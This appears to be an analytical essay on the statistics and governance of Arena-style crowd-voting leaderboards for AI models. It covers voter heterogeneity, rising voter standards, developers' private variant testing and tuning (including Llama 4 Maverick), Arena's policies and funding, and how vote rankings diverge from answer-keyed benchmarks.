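A vote records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A by 300 rating points and 40% prefer model B by 600. A wins 85% of the first group's votes and 3% of the second's, or 52% overall, so it leads by about 15 points. But if each preference counts in proportion to its strength, B leads by 60 points on average. The second group's preference is twice as strong, but this barely affects the overall win rate because B's 97% share of that group's votes is already close to the maximum.

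If each person votes once, the leaderboard shows only that A got 52% of the votes, however many people vote. Ten comparisons per person on the same kind of task would reveal the difference between the groups, because people in the first would choose A eight or nine times and people in the second would choose B nearly every time.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many repeated votes a leaderboard needs. They assume that each person's choices on a given task follow the Bradley–Terry model and that strengths of preference have a known upper limit. The obvious method estimates each person's preference from their repeated votes, lowers any estimate above the limit to the limit, and averages the results. Lowering the highest estimates biases the average, and the number of repeats needed to overcome this bias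 grows at least as fast as 1/gap², where the gap is the smallest difference in average preference between two models. Halving the gap therefore requires about four times as many repeats.

Aiyer and Shao show that correcting the bias makes the number of repeats grow only with the logarithm of 1/gap, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. They prove that no method can make it grow more slowly in the worst case. If the site draws the number of repeats at random for each person and task, the average stays constant, though a few people get many more.

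By January 2024, Arena had collected fewer than three votes per person, usually on different prompts and different pairs of models. Its scores therefore measure how many votes each model wins and can't be read as average strength of preference.

### Rankings for several groups

A ranking can also leave out a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. In one population, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The Bradley–Terry model ranks a, b and c highest, though they are the minority's three least favourite models. A second population has the same win rate for every pair of models, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Arena's method ranks the models the same way for both populations, because it pools the votes without tracking who cast them.

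To avoid this, Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule they call local stability. A top-k list passes unless more than 1/k of the people prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first population, the top three fail because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c. Their method builds the list in rounds, each time adding models for the people whom the earlier choices serve badly.

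The new method was tested on simulated voters whose tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 categories of Arena prompts. When people within a category were most alike, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both broke the rule. The new method's lists always followed it. But the simulation assumed that voters cluster by category, so it can't show that real voters do. The method can't be applied to the votes Arena already has, because it must choose each person's next comparison from their earlier answers, and the number of comparisons per person grows with the length of the list.

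Other proposals split the existing votes. Arena's public data include nothing about who the voters are, so the language of the prompt is the only clue to which group a voter belongs to (*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, 2026). In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings by language, language family and task to about 89,000 decisive votes and 19,000 ties on 52 models. In the rankings for single language families, the global top five were on average 5 to 14 places away from their global ranks. Scores within a language were spread up to a hundred times as widely as the global scores, which Moondra and colleagues interpret as a sign that speakers of the same language agree with one another.

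Part of that spread comes from small samples. Moondra and colleagues fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes. With only 50 votes, 52 models average fewer than two appearances each. Many will have won or lost every battle, which pushes their fitted scores towards infinity. The paper reports smaller spreads for random groups of votes, which suggests that language has a real effect if those groups were equally small.

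They also found that 72% of decisive votes cancelled out, meaning that another vote on the same pair went the other way. This finding is weaker than it seems, because the same share would cancel if one model beat another 64% to 36%, even if all the voters had the same tastes and the models simply varied from prompt to prompt.

Moondra and colleagues also found that a portfolio of five rankings covers over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the rankings predicts it with enough confidence. High coverage doesn't show that there are five kinds of voter, because two rankings could cover every decisive vote if one were the exact reverse of the other and both had large gaps between models. The researchers also measured each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. A fairer test would assign each language its own ranking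 in advance and see whether it predicts new votes better than the global ranking does.

### The same models, judged more harshly

Voters can also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied this with frozen models, whose versions never change. From Arena's public log for May 2023 to August 2024, they kept the 33 models that developers had published as dated versions and the 73 with fixed open weights. These models met in 2,231 pairs, which received 1,260,967 votes. They compared each pair's votes only with votes on the same pair at other times, which removed the effect of better models arriving on the site.

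The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. The share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The models were the same, so the change had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on different parts of the data:

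| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter, same pair of models | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder questions are an unlikely explanation for the rise, since it also occurred on easy prompts. The log contains no text, though, so prompts may have changed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The same-voter rows show that the rise doesn't come only from new people replacing old ones. But a "voter" here is a network address, which several people might share, and the row for the same voter and pair is based on only 11,642 votes.

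Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so experience on Arena can't be the whole cause. Voters were no harsher immediately after a battle that included a strong model. Chen and colleagues think people's standards follow the general progress of AI, including the AI they use elsewhere. That would fit with "both are bad" getting about a fifth of all votes at both the start and end of the period, even though the average model on the site had improved a great deal. The data can't show whether people had come to expect more or had become better at spotting flaws.

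### Why relative votes held up better

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while the share of ties stayed flat. The stronger model won 66.5% of the remaining decisive votes in 2024, with a trend of 0.00 percentage points a month (standard error 0.13).

Suppose a visitor perceives A's answer as a 7 out of 10 and B's as a 5. If the lowest quality they accept is 4 or 6, they choose A, and if it rises to 8, they press "both are bad". A higher standard never makes them choose B. Rising standards would, however, distort the results of a site that asked for marks out of ten or tracked how often people reject each model. Of the 18 frozen models with enough votes to follow separately, 17 had a significant rise in rejections, so on such a site 17 unchanged models would have appeared to get worse.

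A higher standard could still have changed the stronger model's share, because it changes which battles end in a decisive vote. In 2024 there was no detectable change. The 95% interval for the change over those 7.4 months runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, or about 15 points of score in either direction for a typical pair. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell in the first months, when there were few votes and few models. From December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below its May level, which corresponds to a score gap roughly 30 to 50 points narrower.

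Linking models from different years through chains of comparisons assumes that the visitors at each link judge in the same way. The 2024 result supports that assumption only for January to August of that year, because the log ends in August.

The way a leaderboard counts votes can also let voters' rising standards affect its scores. Arena's older code treats "both are bad" as a tie, which gives each model half a win. If the stronger model wins 66.5% of decisive votes, and those make up 70% of all votes, its overall score is 61.6%, or a lead of 82 points. If decisive votes then drop to 56% of the total, about the fall that Chen and colleagues measured over 2024, its lead shrinks to 65 points. With ties and "both are bad" votes left out, the lead is 119 points in both cases. Under the older rule, an equally strong preference would therefore produce a smaller lead in late 2024 than in January.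 Leaving out "both are bad" votes would avoid this.

### Correcting the drift with frozen models

Because voters' standards rose at about the same rate for all models, some models can serve as a reference for others. Chen and colleagues tested this on the same 18 models. For each model, they measured the monthly change in "both are bad" votes among pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that from the model's own change. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

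A leaderboard could use the same correction to measure whether models are giving acceptable answers more often. Suppose visitors reject both answers in 18% of a model's battles in January and in 22% in June, after the developer has updated it. If the rate for frozen pairs rose by 8 percentage points over the same months, the corrected June figure is 14%, so the update improved the model even though the raw rate rose.

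Arena anchors the relative scores in its charts by holding Mixtral 8x7B's score constant. This sets the zero point but would not show that gaps between models are narrowing. To detect that, Arena would have to keep matching at least two frozen models of different strength against each other and check each month whether the gap between them stays the same. About 4,700 battles a month would give it an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point change from a given true gap.

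Frozen models still receive new prompts each month, so a change in what visitors ask could also affect the reference these models provide. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter reference, in which visitors judge saved answers to a fixed set of prompts. They also propose asking visitors in every battle which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

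## Private testing, selection and tuning for the leaderboard

Voters' habits and standards affect Arena's scores unintentionally, but developers can also raise a score deliberately before release without making the model more capable. Arena lets them enter unreleased variants under codenames and see how each one scores before choosing which to publish. They can also train on the prompts that Arena's visitors send to their models.

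### Choosing the best of N variants

If a developer enters several identical copies of a model under different codenames, their scores will scatter around the true value because each copy collects different votes. With *n* votes per copy, the standard error of each score is 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average.

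With two copies, the scores end up 1.13 standard errors apart on average, and the higher one lies half that distance above the true value. For larger N, let F(x) be the probability that one copy scores below x. The probability that all N copies do is F(x)^N, which is smaller, so a low maximum becomes less likely with every copy the developer adds. Averaging over this distribution gives

expected highest score = true score + m × 347/√n

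where m depends only on N.

| Copies entered | m | Gain with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The table includes a row for 27 copies because Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants from Meta on Arena shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. If all 27 had been identical and had 3,000 votes each, the best score would have been about 13 points too high (2.00 × 6.3). That equals only 1.8 percentage points of win rate, but it would span about 13 places in the crowded part of the November 2026 leaderboard.

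The gain grows slowly with N, so the exact count matters little. Some of Meta's 27 variants may have been candidates for different models in the Llama 4 family, and some may have collected few votes, but with 15 copies instead of 27, the gain would still be 11 points.

Singh and colleagues approximate m as √(2 ln N), which is close only when N is very large. For 27 copies, it gives 2.57 instead of 2.00. Their figure of 17.7 points for 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each should therefore be about 14.

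### Luck and real differences between variants

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. If Arena pools them with the old votes, a 13-point error based on 3,000 votes falls to about 6 points after 3,000 new votes and to 2.5 after 12,000 new votes. If Arena discards the old votes, the error disappears immediately.

Developers have little reason to test identical copies, though. Real variants differ in their post-training, so some write longer answers or sound friendlier, and voters like some of them better. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and the highest is on average 42 points above the family's mean. True differences and sampling error contribute to that lead in proportion to their variances, so about 38 of the 42 points are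 a real difference in how much voters like the variant, and new votes would remove only the 4 points that are luck.

The 38 points fairly reflect which variant people prefer, but they are much weaker evidence of capability, because all 27 variants come from the same training run and the developer chose among them by popularity.

Selection also distorts comparisons between companies. If one developer's variants average 30 points below a rival's only entry, the developer can still expect to publish a score 12 points above the rival's. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the weaker of two model families also came out ahead because only its maker could test several variants.

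### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1,417 points on Arena. That score put it in second place. The version people could download was a different one.

Arena's statement, reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), said that Meta should have made clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to tighten its policy, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. The downloadable version entered at 32nd, well over 100 points below the experimental one.

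The two versions ranked thirty places apart because Meta had tuned the experimental one to please voters. Luck can't explain a gap that large, and the experimental version still ranked seventh of the 45 models in the battles that Arena released in July 2025. Training compute can't explain the gap either, because the two versions were variants of one model.

The case doesn't show how much of the gap came from private testing. Meta could have used what it already knew about Arena's voters to build a chattier model and entered only that one. With 27 variants on the site, it could also check which kinds of tuning worked.

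### How the researchers counted private variants

Arena does not announce private tests, so Singh and colleagues had to look for them. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Arena discards votes from such conversations, and the researchers voted only for ties as a further precaution. They found 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, plus another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images.

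The counts depend on models correctly identifying their makers, which they sometimes fail to do. The counts also cover only the weeks around the Llama 4 release, when Meta had more reason to test than usual. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

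### Identical copies under two names

In the paper's best-known experiment, run in March 2025, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different codenames without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 points and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

The measured 17-point gap isn't surprising, because each score had a margin of about ±21 points, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes. The margin on the gap was therefore about ±30 points, and two identical copies would end up at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a developer can gain places by entering a model twice and keeping the better score. Doing so would raise the score by about 6 points on average.

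The researchers also entered a more informative pair, two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B that had both reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The margin of error on that 38-point gap is about ±34, so some of the difference is probably real, though we can't infer from one pair how far apart variants usually are.

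### Who gets the battles and the prompts

Developers also gain from the data that battles produce. When a developer serves its model through its own interface, Arena sends it every prompt the model must answer. A developer whose models appear in more battles therefore collects more visitor prompts.

In the battles Singh and colleagues collected, the highest daily share for a single model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. The selection effect inflates these figures too, because each is the highest of many daily shares, most of them based on 100 to 200 battles. It inflates them more for companies with many models. But one of Google's private models appeared in 52 of 152 battles on 31 January 2025, far more than chance would explain if the site was sampling models equally.

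From the number of battles each company's models had fought, they estimated the shares of all the data on Arena:

| Group | Estimated share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

Old models also disappear from battles at different rates. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing without notice, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. About 80% of proprietary models had dropped out, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models. A retired model's score stays on the leaderboard, but it reflects the prompts and voters from when the model was active. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The simulation assumed large differences between the tasks (one model beat another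 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so it shows that the problem can occur but not how serious it is on Arena.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Past Arena prompts are a useful guide to future ones because visitors repeat their own and one another's questions. This weakens the protection against training for the leaderboard that a steady supply of new questions is supposed to provide. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about a fifth. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

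To see how much a developer could gain from training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with the same amount of training but different shares of data from Arena battles. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's researchers had selected from real battles. Singh and colleagues also tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

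| Share of Arena data in the tuning mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is where the paper's widely quoted 112% gain comes from. This would be a gain of about 200 points on Arena's scale if human voters responded as GPT-4o did. The knowledge score didn't improve.

This is good evidence that tuning can raise an Arena-style score a lot while leaving at least one measure of capability unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the model didn't really improve. Tuning of this kind rarely adds much academic knowledge, and a model that wins only 23.5% of comparisons has much room to improve at answering open-ended requests. Some of the gain may have been an improvement that users of any chatbot would notice. A test with right answers in coding or mathematics, on prompts unlike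 Arena's, would have helped to separate such improvement from gains specific to Arena.

Using ArenaHard adds some uncertainty. Its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings, but that figure comes from models not tuned the way this experiment's were. A model trained on Arena's data might score higher with GPT-4o as the judge than with human voters, or the reverse.

### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and several of its objections are right.

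The main dispute is over the size of the selection effect. The study's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected, correctly, that these numbers follow from the spread of scores the researchers chose for their simulation. By the formula above, the 100-point gain requires variants with a standard deviation of 65 points, and the 50-point gain requires 27. A standard deviation of 27 is about what the two Aya Vision 32B variants would suggest, while 65 looks too high for ordinary variants.

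Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula gives 14, or about 12 after allowing for ties, so Arena's arithmetic is sound. But *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, explains that the simulated submissions were identical, so any gain could come only from luck. The two sides were estimating different things, and testing variants that really differ is closer to what developers do.

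Fresh votes quickly remove the part of the bias that comes from luck, as Arena claims, but not the part that comes from a variant's appeal to voters. Arena accepts that the second kind of gain lasts, but regards it as legitimate. It wrote that any sizeable boost has to come from "substantial model improvements", and in a statement quoted by The Decoder it called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit people's preferences. This position is reasonable if the leaderboard's purpose is to find the model people like best, but the case of Llama 4 Maverick shows why the same reasoning fails if the purpose is to measure capability.

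Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with each other. Arena is right, but a developer could still publish the higher score.

Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said any developer could test as many variants as its system could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and Cohere had run no private tests before the study. Permission to test many variants does little for developers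 who don't know about it or can't afford to build them.

Arena also objected that the study's 8.8% figure for open models left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The shares in the table above add up to 38.6% for both kinds of open model, so the two estimates are close when they cover the same categories. Most of the data still went to proprietary developers. Arena was right that the 112% gain came from a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how many points a developer would gain on the live site.

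Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and said it did so to improve the experience for visitors. It also argues that its reweighting of votes keeps the scores unbiased, but reweighting doesn't give developers whose models were shown less often any of the prompts they missed.

### The rules in late 2026

As of late October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants before release. The only limit on the number is "our system's constraints". A private test runs until the score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then gives the developer the results and has no rule requiring anyone to publish the scores of the variants that lost. A developer can't stop a public model's test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score.

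If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes. In 2025, Arena proposed marking scores as provisional only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and requiring 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every privately tested model, but it has no stated vote threshold, and it is unclear whether the earlier votes still count. Whether or not they do, the rule only guards against scores that are high by luck.

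The rules on switching versions are stricter. A developer that wants a leaderboard score at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make that model generally available within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These rules would have applied to Llama 4 Maverick. A developer can still release a model tuned for Arena's voters, as long as the public gets the same one.

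Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. Arena has adopted their proposal for a public list of retired models, and its policy now describes the sampling of public models as "typically uniform", with adjustments. It has not banned withdrawing scores or limited private variants, which the researchers suggested capping at three at a time. Its policy also does not commit it to retiring open and proprietary models at equal rates.

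Arena still gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, capped the votes LMArena shared at 20%, but the current version gives no percentage.

These rules govern how developers enter models, but *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that preference leaderboards are also vulnerable to vote manipulation.

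### Who pays Arena

Arena's paid service, AI Evaluations, sells model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's visitors. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, the service went on sale in September 2025, and its revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. Customers pay according to how much they use, so revenue could fall just as quickly.

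*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. In January it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, when its annualised revenue was $30 million.

None of this shows that a customer has ever bought a better rank, and Arena would lose much of its value if people came to believe that one had. But a company that charges by use has a reason to welcome more testing, and limits on private variants would restrict its customers. Singh and colleagues found that the votes Arena releases leave out the private battles, so only Arena and the developer can see how many variants a published model beat to get its place.

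## How rankings compare with tests that have right answers

If votes track capability, a crowd ranking should put AI models in roughly the same order as tests with an answer key do. The most careful comparison uses French votes from Compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues ranked 116 models from these votes, then looked up the same models' results on seven measures that involve no voting. They counted a result only if it came from the identical version of the model with the same reasoning setting, which left between 10 and 38 models per measure.

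The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. It works somewhat like Arena's scoring, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index score to its expected result on that benchmark. Epoch AI estimates the models' scores and the benchmarks' difficulties together from all the results. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The method needs results between 0 and 1, so the index leaves out leaderboards with Elo-style scores, including Arena.

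The table gives rank correlations between each measure and three versions of the French ranking.

| Measure | Models | Raw votes | Formatting controlled | Formatting, length and language controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (regularly replaced questions) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
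| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The two measures that cover the most models agree fairly well with the raw votes. For comparison, the French ranking had a correlation of 0.792 with Arena's raw ranking, over 49 models. So the French votes agreed with the Epoch index nearly as well as with another crowd's votes.

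The lower figures are based on few models. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.51 to 0.85 for the Epoch correlation and −0.09 to 0.76 for the LiveBench correlation. They overlap too much to tell whether French votes track LiveBench less well.

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, but none of the changes is distinguishable from zero. The measures share many of the same models, so the seven drops are not independent evidence. On the Epoch index the change was −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054, so the control is unlikely to have raised agreement there by much more than 0.05.

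The full control lowered the correlation on six measures. The change on the Epoch index was −0.081 (−0.199 to +0.005). The correlation rose only on Aider Polyglot, where the comparison covers ten models and the interval for the change is −0.192 to +0.549. If the controls removed only bias, agreement with the tests should have gone up. The results therefore slightly support the view that the full control also removes some of the effect of model quality. However, the 38 models matched to the Epoch index don't include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, for which the question matters most because they moved furthest on Compar:IA's public leaderboard when the site turned its control on.

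A correlation of 0.7 also allows large reversals between individual models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 on the Epoch index, and its older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, however, Flash ranked 5th and Pro 15th. Flash still ranked higher with the site's style control on, at 12th to Pro's 27th.

### Why agreement fades among the strongest models

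The 38 models range from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Two rankings can agree well across such a range because both put GPT-5 above a small model from 2024, and still disagree about the order of the ten best models. Correlations tend to be lower among models with similar scores, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. The real differences between such models are smaller, but the factors that make votes and test results differ, such as style, have as much effect as before.

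If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, a standard formula gives the correlation within a narrower group:

r = R × u / √(1 − R² + R² × u²)

R is the correlation across all the models, and u is the spread of scores in the group divided by the spread of scores across all the models. With R at 0.717, the formula gives:

| Spread of the group's scores, relative to all models | Correlation within the group | Chance that the higher-ranked of two models is the more capable |
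|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.72 | 75% |
| Half | 0.46 | 65% |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 58% |
| A tenth | 0.10 | 53% |

The last column assumes bell-shaped distributions and is approximate. Arena's leading models fall near the third row. The 45 models in its July 2025 data had scores with a standard deviation of about 55 points. The top 30 on the text leaderboard of November 2026 spanned 45 points, which gives a standard deviation of about 13 if they were evenly spaced, just under a quarter of the July 2025 figure. So if Arena's scores tracked capability as well as the French votes did, its order within the top 30 would identify the more capable of two models only a little more often than a coin toss.

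High correlations between leaderboards need the same caution. ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings is weak evidence of whether harder prompts would reorder the leading models, unless the models compared were all close in strength.

### Equal votes, unequal test scores

In late 2026, Anthropic had five models within a few places of one another on Arena, which makes them a natural test. The table shows their scores on the text leaderboard of 23 November, as IT之家 listed them, and on the Epoch index. It also includes Google's Gemini 4 Argon for comparison.

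| Model and Arena setting | Arena score | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,504 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,503 | 174 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,503 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 | 157 |

The five Claude models span three points on Arena and 18 on the Epoch index. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* page, that model, released in February 2026, now ranks 37th of 240 on the index. On Arena it was still 8th of more than 400. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set the index's record in November. Yet the two models had the same Arena score, with a margin of error of about ±9 points on the gap between them, so visitors would choose Fable 5.2 over Opus 4.6 between 48.6% and 51.4% of the time.

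An 18-point gap on the Epoch index is large, nearly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. If that relation still held, 18 points would mean a horizon about 12 times as long.

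The index scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a 95% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so the data don't show clearly how it compares with Fable 5.1. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can move a score by a point or two. Both effects are far too small to explain a gap of 18. The two columns may also reflect different reasoning settings, since Epoch AI lists one score per model while Arena lists a model at a particular setting.

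A second comparison uses matching settings, with Meta's Muse Wonder and Fable 5.2 both at "Max" in both rankings. Muse Wonder scored 1,511 on the same text leaderboard, eight points above Fable 5.2. But on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest of any model (Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis' *Meta*). Two of the index's nine tests had minor updates between the two scores, but these are unlikely to account for much of the 21-point gap.

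Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. Muse Wonder therefore trails Fable 5.2 by about as much as Opus 5.5 gains between its lowest and highest settings, 23 points. On Arena, Muse Wonder leads Fable 5.2 by eight points, with a margin of about ±11. The votes are compatible with a tie, but hardly with a meaningful lead for Fable 5.2, which could be ahead by about three points at most.

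Other pairs of models show the same mismatch. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 both had 1,482 points on Arena, while Artificial Analysis scored them 46 and 32. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. A month later, no OpenAI model was in the top ten on Arena's text leaderboard.

Voters can also prefer an older model to its successor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026 with a focus on programming and multi-step reasoning, and it briefly led an Artificial Analysis test of professional tasks. In IT之家's 30 November digest, it had 1,482 points on the text leaderboard, 21 fewer than Opus 4.6. With that gap, voters should choose the newer model in about 47% of battles.

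### What a vote can register

A vote can reflect a gain in capability only if the prompt requires the new capability and the voter can see the difference. Each condition often fails. If someone asks for the boiling point of water on Mont Blanc, every leading model will probably answer correctly, so the comparison doesn't show which is more capable. If someone asks for a difficult proof, one model may get it wrong and the voter may not notice.

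A simple model puts numbers on this. Let *d* be the share of battles in which only A's answer is right, minus the share in which only B's is. Let *s* be the chance that a visitor notices when one answer is right and the other wrong. Visitors who notice vote for the right answer, and everyone else chooses at random. Then

A's win rate = 50% + (d × s) / 2

| Net share of battles that A alone gets right (*d*) | Visitors always notice | Half notice | A quarter notice |
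|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 35 | 17 | 9 |
| 20% | 70 | 35 | 17 |
| 40% | 147 | 70 | 35 |

A 21-point difference in test scores would become a lead of about 74 points on Arena if visitors asked the test's questions and spotted every error. If only one battle in fifty shows the difference and half the visitors notice, the lead is about three points. The manner of the answers can easily outweigh that, and perhaps did in the case of Muse Wonder and Fable 5.2. (The Intelligence Index is a weighted mixture of different kinds of score, so treating its points as a share of tasks solved is only a rough guide.)

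Arena's typical prompts are much smaller than the tasks on which the leading models now differ. Most early conversations on the site ended after one exchange, whereas Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes on average to finish an Intelligence Index task, at a cost of $26.54. In one of the index's tests, a model changes the code of a real open-source project and is graded on whether the maintainers would accept the change. Another consists of research-level physics problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that the model would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and that its advantage lay in hard, complex or long tasks. These are one user's impressions, but they fit the votes, which left the two models three points apart on the text leaderboard.

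### Do voters notice errors?

It is harder to measure how often voters notice mistakes. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI answers, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, which the voter could have checked with a calculator. In another battle, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer had it right.

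These examples show that wrong answers sometimes win, but the 52% figure is weak evidence of how often. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes or who judged them again, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Careful judges also often disagree that much. In Jha's study, two screened experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, so a voter who disagrees with a Surge AI rater half the time may judge as well as another expert would.

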